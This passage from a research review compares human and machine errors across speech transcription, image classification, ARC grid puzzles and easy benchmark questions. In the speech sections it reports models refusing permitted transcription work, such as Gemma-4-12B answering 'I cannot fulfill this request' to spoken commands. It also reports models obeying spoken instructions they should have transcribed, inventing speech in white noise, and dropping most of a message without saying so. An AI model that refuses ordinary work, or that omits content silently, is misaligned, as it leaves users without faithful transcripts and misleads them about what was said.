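On the medical dictation, correcting Gemini's draft lowered the error rate by 0.88 points without the audio and 0.79 points with it. The audio reduced breakages by 1.72 points, but it also reduced repairs by 0.74 points and left 1.08 points more inserted words, which cancelled the gain. Many of these insertions would not bother a reader. Some came from writing "post operative" where the reference had "postoperative", and others came from transcribing an "uh" in the recording.

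Gemini made fewer repairs with the audio than without it when correcting its own draft, but more when correcting another recogniser's output. In one case the other recogniser had written "see you soon" for "seizure", and Gemini fixed this only when it had the recording. One possible reason for the difference is that Gemini had already used the recording to write its own draft, so a second pass added nothing new.

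However, the instructions also differed. The text-only instructions for correcting the other recogniser barred Gemini from adding or deleting words, which ruled out changing "see you soon" to "seizure". The extra repairs may be partly due to looser instructions. The drop in breakages is harder to explain by looser instructions, because the stricter ones should have prevented damage.

Access to the audio did not help every model. Voxtral, an open model from Mistral, rarely changed anything, and having the audio did not consistently reduce the errors it introduced. Even with the audio, OpenAI's GPT Audio introduced errors into 21.3% and 31.4% of the correct transcripts in two of the three sets.

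### Translating, obeying, repeating and deleting

Models that take audio directly can also follow the language in a recording at the expense of the sound. Kuang and colleagues describe four ways in which this happens:

- The model translates speech that it should transcribe. When a speaker mixes Chinese and English, for example, it may write everything in one language.
- It carries out a spoken instruction. If the speaker says "please translate", it translates when it should write those words down.
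- It repeats a word or phrase that the speaker did not repeat.
- It leaves out most of what the speaker said.

The researchers selected recordings on which each model failed, so their tests do not show how common these errors are.

Their remedy, acoustic reranking, changes how the model chooses each token. Normally it takes the most probable one. With reranking, it first makes a shortlist of tokens that are nearly as probable:

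P(token) ≥ e^(−0.6) × P(most probable token)

Since e^(−0.6) is about 0.55, a token must be at least 55% as probable as the most probable token to make the shortlist. The method then scores the shortlist against the sound. It combines the audio into a single list of numbers, using the model's attention weights to determine how much each part of the recording contributes at that moment. The model's output layer turns this list into a score for every token, and the method picks the shortlisted token with the highest score.

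Suppose someone says the English word "meeting" in a Chinese sentence. The model gives the Chinese word for "meeting" a probability of 0.40, the English "meeting" 0.30 and "eating" 0.05 (these numbers are also invented). The cut-off is 0.22, so "eating" is excluded, however well it matches the sound. The other two words remain, and the English "meeting" is chosen because it fits the recording better.

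Across four recognisers, reranking removed 39–57% of the failures found by an automatic detector, and changed the word error rate on ordinary speech by about 0.1 points or less. But removing a failure often did not produce a correct transcript. Of 3,997 cases the researchers followed up, 28.8% became faithful transcripts, 52.0% became ordinary recognition errors, and the rest were still hallucinations. Reranking also needed the shortlist, because the word error rate on ordinary speech rose by more than 600 percentage points when the researchers used the sound score to choose from the whole vocabulary.

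Commercial systems can lose a language too. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven dictation systems on recordings that joined clips in English and another language. When only English was selected, Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, Deepgram and a version of Whisper lost the other language in 86–99% of the recordings. OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe lost it in at most 20%. Some users who select English may want the other language left out, but the transcript does not show that anything is missing.

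### Refusing to transcribe a command

The clearest case of confusing speech with instructions comes from a study of people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech hard to control and often hard to understand. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested ten models on 11,218 recordings to see whether a description of the speaker's condition would help, as it might help a human listener.

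Voxtral's word error rate rose from 13.9% without a description of the speaker to 18.9% with one. A description of a different speaker gave 19.0%, and unrelated text of the same length gave 17.0%. Adding text evidently affected the model more than what the text said about the speaker.

When given a description, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24% of the time, up from 2.4% without one. The rate reached 52% on commands to digital assistants, which the model treated as requests addressed to it, replying "I cannot fulfill this request". Letting it reason before answering reduced refusals to below 2%, but its word error rate with the description stayed at about 50%. Other failures included paraphrasing, switching to German or Chinese, and imitating the speech difficulties in the description.

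Further training on dysarthric speech cut Voxtral's error rate to about 6.7%, and descriptions no longer increased it. Moure and colleagues conclude that the problem was a lack of suitable training rather than the models' design.

Text-only correctors can also respond to the text instead of correcting it. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a model given "where is the nist hotel" to correct replied that it could not answer the question.

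### Speech in white noise

In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a clip of white noise and asked what the speaker said. Six reported speech. Phi-4-Multimodal answered "and subscribe for more videos!" and MiMo-Audio answered "Thank you for watching!", both similar to the phrases Whisper invents. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "She asked if I had seen the movie." GPT-4o-Audio produced a passage about the rising cost of higher education. Only Step-Audio-2-Mini got full credit, for answering that there was white noise.

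Ten of the eleven models scored below 9% on 192 questions of this kind. Some of their errors may not have been invented speech, because the researchers also marked "static" and "I don't know" as errors. LLaMA-Omni2 scored 99.93%, but it responded to the example clip by saying it had no access to the recording, so its score may reflect a tendency to refuse.

The question was also misleading because it implied there was a speaker. People can miss false assumptions too, as the Moses illusion shows, but a person listening to white noise has an obvious reason to object.

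Newer models still give answers that the audio does not support. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 36.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash on questions about speech, music and other sounds. All ten models in that test hallucinated least on speech. Transcription also gets worse on difficult recordings. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found low hallucination rates for two models on parliamentary speeches, but up to 20% on CallHome telephone calls.

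### What a human typist might do

One of Fang and colleagues' correctors changed "it must remember be one or the other" to "It must be remembered to be one or the other." Many human typists would tidy a speaker's grammar in a similar way, and some employers would want them to.

Whether tidying counts as an error depends on the purpose of the transcript. An email is better without repetitions and false starts, but a court may need them. Mansoor and colleagues, who work for a dictation company, had one person read 106 messages aloud. The reader often repeated or corrected words, so the researchers scored the systems against both the script and the spoken words. On the messages recorded in a quiet room, Gemini's clean-up setting lowered its error rate against the script from 6.9% to 3.9%. Against the spoken words, the rate was 3.7% without the setting and 4.6% with it, a difference that could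 be due to chance.

A typist could also write "oxycontin" for an unfamiliar drug name, since people tend to fall back on familiar words. Typists also commonly miss a few words. But a competent typist would not type "two" nine times in a row, as one of Fang and colleagues' correctors did, or leave out most of a message without saying so.

Typists obey some spoken instructions. Someone taking dictation who hears "new paragraph" is supposed to start one without typing those words. The typist can tell that this instruction is meant for them and that "please translate", in a letter to a translator, is not. A bilingual typist might misjudge an ambiguous case, but would be very unlikely to refuse to type a command to a digital assistant because they could not carry it out.

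Even ordinary tidying can do harm when the speaker depends on the machine to be understood. Moure and colleagues warn that a model may turn impaired speech into something more fluent that the speaker did not mean. Listeners who find the speaker hard to follow may then have only the fluent version to rely on.

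## Image recognition and the measurement of shared errors

Human and machine errors are easier to compare in image recognition than in speech transcription. A transcript can go wrong in many ways, and typists and speech recognisers rarely work under the same conditions. In image recognition, a person and a neural network can label the same picture from the same list of objects, and each answer is either right or wrong. Researchers can then check whether people and networks fail on the same pictures.

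### From accuracy to error consistency

Two observers, human or machine, can be equally accurate without making the same errors. Suppose each names 80 out of 100 pictures correctly. They may both fail on the same 20, so that neither can correct the other, or each may fail on 20 that the other names correctly, so that at least one of them is right about every picture.

Counting how often the two agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong, does not settle the matter, because accurate observers agree on most pictures even if their errors are unrelated. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, they are both right with probability p₁p₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Therefore:

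expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two observers who are each 95% accurate would agree on 90.5% of the pictures by chance alone.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to correct for this. It uses Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's judgements:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

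A kappa of 1 means the two observers fail on exactly the same items, and 0 means they share no more errors than expected by chance. For two observers who are each 80% accurate, the agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they agree on 80% of the pictures, kappa is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. If they agree on 70%, kappa is 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06. The table shows what these figures mean for 100 pictures.

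| | Unrelated errors | 70% agreement | 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 65 | 70 |
| Only one right | 32 | 30 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.06 | 0.375 |

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more intuitive meaning. Two equally accurate observers would have a kappa of 0.375 if one copied the other on 37.5% of the items and worked independently on the rest. The committees of people and the Anthropic model compared at the start had a kappa of about 0.39.

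Error consistency does not depend on what the wrong answers were. If a person calls a bear a dog and a network calls it a truck, that counts as a shared error.

### People and networks on the same pictures

Geirhos and colleagues compared how people and sixteen neural networks classified ordinary photographs and three sets of altered pictures: 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes, and 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The networks had all learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ten people had classified the altered pictures in an earlier experiment, and two had classified the photographs. They saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck".

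On the mixed pictures, where the shape counted as the right answer, the average kappa between two people was 0.331. It was only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual system of primates. The kappa between the two networks was 0.711. On all three sets of altered pictures, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another.

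The researchers concluded that people and networks very probably use different strategies. Some of their figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear. As Klein and colleagues point out, kappa cannot be high when two observers differ greatly in accuracy. On the line drawings, people averaged 87% accuracy and ResNet-50 14%. Even if a person had recognised every drawing that ResNet-50 did, kappa would have been only about 0.05. On the mixed pictures the accuracies were 78% and 18%, which limits kappa to about 0.12. The near-zero results on these two sets therefore mostly reflect the networks' low accuracy.

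The silhouettes are a fairer test because ResNet-50 recognised 54% of them and people about 75%, which allows a kappa of up to about 0.55. On these pictures the gap between people and networks was narrower, and networks that did better on ImageNet were more consistent with people.

### How certain the measurements are

Error consistency is also noisy, and researchers had usually reported it without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate one. They drew items at random from a test, allowing repeats, to make a sample as large as the original, and then recalculated kappa. They repeated this thousands of times and took the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. In their simulations, a test with 400 items could have an interval 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the reported gap between people and machines.

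Klein and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 benchmark with 52 networks and 17 kinds of distorted picture. People were still more consistent with one another than the networks were with people. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, since every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. They compared the original ranking with the rankings from the resampled data using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. Large differences between networks were therefore fairly stable, but small ones were little evidence that one network should rank above another.

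The same problem affects Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour. The best network on its error consistency test was a version of CLIP, which learned by matching images with captions. Given the confidence intervals, any of the other networks in the top ten could have been second. The intervals are estimates, because the benchmark does not store the networks' individual answers.

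Klein and colleagues recommend testing each observer on at least 1,000 items, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%, because very accurate observers make too few errors to compare. If one observer is perfect, kappa is zero no matter how the other performs.

A different measure casts doubt on the finding that networks are unusually alike. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they calculated how strongly the brain activity for each picture favoured one category over the other. They did the same with the internal numbers of 43 networks, then correlated the results. The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between monkeys and networks.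 Networks that did better on ImageNet tended to correlate less with the monkeys. The networks resembled one another about as much as the two monkeys did. The study used only two animals and measured brain activity rather than behaviour, so it does not overturn the 2020 result, but it suggests that the gap between networks and primates is easier to reproduce than the close likeness among networks.

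### When machines are more accurate than people

Current models often do better than people on such tests, so poor performance can no longer explain a low kappa. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on four tasks based on Gestalt psychology, which studies how people organise what they see into wholes. One task reused 80 of the silhouettes from the earlier experiment, along with the ten people's answers.

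People recognised 71.9% of these silhouettes, and the average kappa between two people was 0.489. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of those, Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5, matched the human kappa. The table gives some of the results.

| Observer | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
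| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.0% | 0.452 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |

ResNet-50 did much better here than in 2020, probably because the researchers had trained a simple classifier on its activations for the other 80 silhouettes. Although it was now about as accurate as people, its errors still matched theirs less closely than another person's would.

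Some models made the same mistakes as people. GPT-5.5 named the right object for 76% of the silhouettes but gave the most common human answer for 80%, so it must have given people's most common wrong answer for some silhouettes that most people got wrong.

Eighty pictures are far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend, so the order of the models in the table is uncertain. People also varied widely, with kappas between pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. Athreya and Malladi interpret the results of the best four models as parity with people, not as a sign that the models are more typical than a typical person. The other 30 models that beat people on accuracy fell short on kappa, with a median of 78% of the human figure. This broader pattern is more secure because it involves so many models.

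A model that resembles people on one task may not on another. In another task, the models picked the odd one out of three objects, and the researchers counted how often they made the usual human choice. Claude Opus 4.6, the most human-like model on silhouettes, did so 40% of the time. Always choosing the object in the same position would have scored 39%. When people are asked again, they repeat the usual choice about 86% of the time. GPT-5.5 did better, at 56%. But in *GestaltBench* (2026), a test of seeing wholes in scattered visual cues, it scored 18%, while two people averaged 67%.

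Human results also depend on how long people can look at an image. The ten people in the silhouette experiment saw each picture only briefly and had 1.5 seconds to answer. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of viewing time by asking people 960 questions about images. In one condition, people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. In another, they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Their accuracy was 66.9% in the first condition and 81.0% in the second. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat people's accuracy in the first condition, but only six did in the second.

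People's errors also became more alike when they had time. The average kappa between one person and the majority of the others rose from 0.37 to 0.63. Hurried people therefore set a lower standard for accuracy and consistency, and a model that matches them might not match people who have time to look carefully.

Even with unlimited time, people and models tended to miss different questions. Each model correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most people got wrong. For the eleven strongest models that read the image and question together, about three-quarters of these came from three of the ten question sets, which include many small details in large images. Models' errors were spread more widely. Kang and colleagues suggest that people may have been unable to make out the small details on a fixed-size screen. Some of the difference between human and machine errors may therefore come from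 eyesight and screens rather than from how people or models interpret images.

### Texture, shape and local detail

One proposed cause of the difference between machine and human errors is that networks rely on textures that people ignore. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment behind this explanation, which used pictures made by copying the surface of one object onto another. The best-known picture shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. People still see a cat, but ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

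Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. A likely reason is that networks can do well on ImageNet without using an object's overall shape. A network limited to combining evidence from patches 9 pixels wide had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

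To remove this shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. The 2020 study found a kappa of 0.195 between this kind of network and people on the mixed pictures, up from 0.068. The rise fits the texture explanation but does not isolate the effect of texture, because the network also gave many more right answers when shape counted as correct, and this alone raises the highest kappa it could reach.

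Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question the original test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the copied textures still contained colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage over shape. People answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

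Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter and disrupted shape by cutting each picture into squares and shuffling them. Shuffling a 3-by-3 grid mainly affects the overall shape, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. The table shows what share of their original accuracy 20 people and three networks kept.

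| Observer | Texture removed | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The basic ResNet-50 depended mostly on local shape. It also lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture, while people lost almost none, so the original claim was not entirely wrong. The filters do not remove a cue completely, and they can introduce artefacts that affect networks more than people. Even so, the two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, so their differences must come from training. An earlier paper, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), likewise found that distorting colours or adding noise or blur during training reduced the preference for texture.

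Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often could not identify the textures in the mixed pictures. When 88 people tried, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale like kappa's, compared with 0.73 for the shapes. With clearer pictures and a new scoring method, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference. But the new method measures how well a network recognises each cue on its own, and a network could recognise both equally well and still classify by texture when the two conflict.

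The simple contrast between networks that rely on texture and people who rely on shape therefore no longer holds. Older networks depended too heavily on small local details such as texture, and better training has reduced this. No one has shown that this dependence explains most of the difference between network and human errors.

Making networks harder to fool does not seem to be enough either. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore tiny changes to a picture that would otherwise alter its answer. Qian and colleagues found that it made networks more like one another but no more like monkeys. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested networks with this resistance on pictures designed to expose their disagreements with people. Even the 17 networks the pictures did not specifically target agreed with people less than people agreed with one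 another.

CLIP came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' test and on the two benchmarks that Klein and colleagues re-examined. It is unclear whether learning from captions makes a network's errors more human, because SigLIP also learned from captions, and on the silhouettes it was more accurate than CLIP but less consistent with people.

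## Wrong answers to abstract grid puzzles

Error consistency does not reflect what the wrong answers were. Puzzles in which the solver draws the answer allow a closer comparison, because a wrong drawing often shows which rule the solver used. On the best-known puzzles of this kind, people and language models follow similar wrong rules but tend to fail on different puzzles.

### The puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 to test whether machines can work out unfamiliar rules. Each puzzle shows usually two to five pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result cell by cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

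In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the other shapes blue. In the first two of the three examples, but not the third, the least common shape is also the rightmost. People's most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red. They had apparently settled on a rule that fit the first two examples and either missed or ignored the third.

In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people and found that different people's wrong answers were often identical, cell for cell. On one puzzle about completing a rotated pattern, 54 people drew the right grid at their first attempt, but more drew one of three particular wrong grids.

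Early comparisons suggested that machines and people made different kinds of errors. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) reports that many human errors on a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles were careless slips or near misses, while errors by GPT-4 and by purpose-built programs were harder to categorise. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, collected answers from 1,729 people to the 800 public ARC puzzles and compared the errors with those of two systems built on language models of the time. Human and machine errors each had about 19% of cells wrong on average, but they differed from each other in about 25% of cells. The researchers concluded that the errors were "of a different nature". The 25% difference is weak evidence for this, because the answers of two people who make different mistakes on a puzzle will also differ from each other.

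### Reconstructing the wrong rule

Two years later, in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the rules behind the same human answers. They expressed each rule as a short program in a language with 160 basic functions for operations such as finding objects, rotating grids and changing colours. Correct programs already existed for 400 of the puzzles, the easier half.

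The method starts with the correct program and one wrong answer. Google's Gemini, a large language model, proposes changes to a few lines of the program that might make it produce that answer. It gets 15 tries, five each with limits of two, four and eight lines. The researchers run each altered program on the test grid and keep it only if its output matches the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in grids of ten or more cells. They also remove any lines that no longer affect the result.

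The program for the puzzle with the red shape needs only one change, which is to replace the instruction that selects the least common shape with one that selects the rightmost. The altered program gets two of the examples right and one wrong.

Gemini's proposed programs are guesses, and running one shows whether it reproduces the person's wrong answer, but not what the person was thinking. When the search succeeded, it typically found two different programs for the same wrong answer.

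### Similar mistakes

LeGris and colleagues applied the method to people and to two language models that anyone can download, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much text it writes before answering. The table gives results for the 400 easier puzzles, which each version attempted ten times. People had up to three attempts at each puzzle, but the first column counts only their first.

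| Solver | Right answers | Wrong answers reproduced | Extra shortening of the rule | Wrong rule fits some examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.4% | 13.9 points | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 14.7 points | 33.6% |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 15.3 points | 33.0% |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 21.1 points | 19.6% |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 24.5 points | 14.7% |

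For every solver, small changes to the correct rule could reproduce at least half of the wrong answers that the researchers analysed.

The wrong rules also tended to be simpler than the right ones. The search favours short programs because it can replace lines but not add them, so the researchers also ran it on right answers for comparison. The resulting programs were 5.2% shorter than the originals, while those for people's wrong answers were 19.1% shorter. One of the harder puzzles requires trying eight rotations and reflections of a pattern to find the one that matches the cells around it. Two common wrong answers used one fixed rotation or reflection, which made 14 lines of the program unnecessary.

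Rules that fit only some of the examples were a minority for every solver, though they were more common for the two most accurate machines than for people. *ConceptARC at Scale* gives further evidence that models find partial rules. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen ten test grids for each of 1,600 new puzzles. It solved at least one of the ten in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. So in about 70% of the puzzles, it solved some grids but not others. Partial rules would explain this, but slips in applying a correct rule could produce the same pattern.

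The most common error was using the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity. It accounted for 45% of the human errors that the method reproduced on the easier puzzles, and 61% of Qwen's. On the 56 puzzles where people and every version of the models each made at least one error that the method reproduced, Qwen's share was 64%. GPT-OSS's share fell from 62% at high effort to 43% at low effort. These percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the errors into categories. In a test on 148 artificial errors of known type, the whole procedure chose the right category at most 76% of the time.

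Errors that fit no category made up 22% of human errors and 33% of those by GPT-OSS at low effort, but only about 10% for each of the better models, Qwen and GPT-OSS at high effort.

LeGris and colleagues suggest that people and models both "satisfice", which means settling for the first rule that seems good enough. Giving GPT-OSS less room to reason made its wrong rules simpler, as this account predicts. Evidence from the order of the examples is less clear. Of people's wrong rules that fitted only some of the examples, 41% fitted those at the start of the list and 17% those at the end, as if people had stopped checking early. But the researchers point out that puzzle designers may put simple examples first, which could also explain the difference. Qwen's partial rules fitted the first and last examples about equally often, at 29% and 28%.

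*PotARCin* (2026) had models judge whether proposed answers to ARC puzzles were valid. The test included several kinds of wrong answer, and the models generally had the most trouble classifying those that people had produced.

### Telling human and machine errors apart

LeGris and colleagues looked for remaining differences by training classifiers (programs that learn to sort items into groups) to tell human errors from machine errors. Their only input was how often each altered program used each of the 160 functions, compared with the correct program.

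The researchers scored the classifiers by AUC. A classifier is given one human error and one machine error on the same puzzle and rates how likely each is to come from a machine. The AUC is the probability that it rates the machine's error higher. A classifier that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

Three types of classifier scored between 0.65 and 0.69, so they would pick the wrong error in about one pair in three. They scored 0.74 to 0.77 against only GPT-OSS at low effort. Against Qwen and GPT-OSS at high effort, the two versions more accurate than people, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, barely better than guessing.

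The low scores do not prove that the better models' errors are more human. Those models made fewer errors, so the classifiers had only 197 and 236 examples to learn from, compared with 991 for GPT-OSS at low effort. Counting functions is also a crude way to describe a rule. Even so, the counts showed that between 10% and 16% of machine errors involved added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, compared with about 5% of human errors. About 12% of human errors involved leaving out a single drawing or colouring step, compared with 2–9% of machine errors.

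### Different puzzles

The clearest difference was in which puzzles people and models got wrong. LeGris and colleagues ranked the 400 puzzles by how often people solved them, and again by how often each version of the models did. The human ranking had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.34 with the models' rankings, which had correlations of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another.

A correlation of 0.34 means that the human ranking accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a machine's ranking. Some of the mismatch is noise, since only about 12 people attempted each puzzle. A rough correction, based on how much human success rates varied from puzzle to puzzle, would raise the correlations to about 0.35–0.40, still below the lowest correlation between machines. However, three of the four machine rankings come from GPT-OSS at different levels of effort, so some similarity among them would be expected.

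Whether a correlation of 0.3 counts as agreement is partly a matter of emphasis. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 between people and reasoning models on deliberately confusing code, and describes them as significant alignment. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports mostly little or no positive correlation between human measures of difficulty and difficulty for language models. In all three studies, knowing only which items people found hard would have been a poor way to predict where a model would fail.

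### Errors outside the comparison

About half of the wrong answers remain unexplained. Some may follow no rule, and others may follow rules more complicated than the correct one. The method tends to miss these more complicated rules because it cannot add lines.

The researchers also removed many wrong answers before the search began, including near misses, blank grids and copies of a grid from the puzzle. This removed 19% of the human errors on the easier puzzles and 12–19% of the machines'. More importantly, they excluded every response in which a model never produced a readable grid, so the likeness holds only for wrong grids. GPT-OSS at high effort produced no readable grid in 411 of its 1,153 wrong responses, and Qwen produced none in 117 of 806.

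The direct comparisons use the 56 shared puzzles, on which humans made 144 errors and each version of the models made between 112 and 221. Both models are open, and the best current models solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles, so they make few errors to study.

A right answer can also come from a rule the puzzle's designers did not intend. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to state the rule they had used on ConceptARC, the simpler set of puzzles. About 27% of the right answers from OpenAI's o3 came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern. For people the figure was about 7%, although the researchers could not classify another 19% or so of the human rules.

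In one of these puzzles, the solver has to remove the top and bottom shapes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed removing the two smallest shapes, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. People looking at coloured shapes would not think of it, because colours have no natural order. The models received the grids as digits, while people saw pictures. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given digits might find the same shortcuts, which nobody has tested. LeGris and colleagues also gave their models digits, so some of the differences they found, including the extra arithmetic, may come from the format.

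### Soup on the table

In everyday reasoning, by contrast, many models fail on the same questions as people. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with a missing word and two options to fill it. In one, soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the soup gets either "warmer" or "colder". Most people and models answer correctly when the soup is on the stove, but both often still answer "warmer" when it is on the table.

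People chose the intended answer 71% of the time, and details that should not matter made a large difference. For example, 79% said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. People were also right more often about whether Chicago is still north of someone who has turned around than about whether a painting is. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind a room, where people seldom think in compass directions.

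People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the missed questions again, and some wrote justifications for them, so the errors were not just lapses of attention. Some of these answers may be reasonable readings, though. Someone reading a story that mentions soup and then a stove could naturally assume that the soup is being heated, and the instructions were only to give the most likely word.

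The researchers sorted the questions into 22 groups by topic and by which part of the scenario was missing. Across these groups, the correlation between human accuracy and the performance of Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, was 0.89. This was the best match among the 46 models, so it overstates how closely models in general match humans, but others showed similar patterns. Within a group, the agreement on individual questions was only moderate.

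Studdiford and Lupyan also switched off parts of the models. Removing the parts that responded most to incidental content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, reduced the models' resemblance to people much more than removing the parts that responded to the logic of the scenario. They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching familiar patterns. For people, they could infer this only from answers, because they could not run the same test on brains.

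The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, largely by avoiding mistakes that people made. On the ARC puzzles, by contrast, the more accurate models gave the wrong answers that were hardest to tell from people's.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A question with two options has only one possible wrong answer, so solvers can differ only in which questions they get wrong. An ARC puzzle has a vast number of possible wrong answers, so two solvers can make the same kind of mistake on different puzzles. A person may therefore find a model's mistake entirely familiar and still have had little chance of guessing which puzzle it would happen on.

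## Frontier models on elementary questions

People often call frontier models, the most capable language models of the day, "jagged" because they are excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) introduced the word in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released as a working paper in 2023. They had 758 management consultants do business tasks with or without GPT-4, a leading model at the time. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On a task the researchers had picked as too hard for the model, consultants who used it were 19% less likely to find the right answer. "Jagged" here describes the model's abilities relative to human expectations, because tasks that seemed equally difficult to the consultants could fall on either side of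 the model's limits.

In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence" after a model incorrectly answered whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, as O'Toole (2026) recounts in *Phrase*, a note on the term's history. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, but a model's often does not.

Testing that contrast requires easy questions, close variants of each one, and several attempts at every question and variant. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built such a test at Google, called *Humanity's First Exam*.

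### Easy questions that models had failed

Models from several companies failed two simple questions about pictures. The first was "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" The correct answer was four. The second was to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The correct answer was green, yellow, white, blue, blue.

The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that call for the same skill. In the neon sign's family, the original asks for the colour of each word's second letter. Of the other two variants, one asks for the colours of all the vowels in a phrase, and the other asks for the colour of the second consonant in each word on a whiteboard. Across the test, 316 of the questions have pictures and the other 228 are text only. The text-only questions include simple arithmetic, sorting lists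 and following odd formatting rules.

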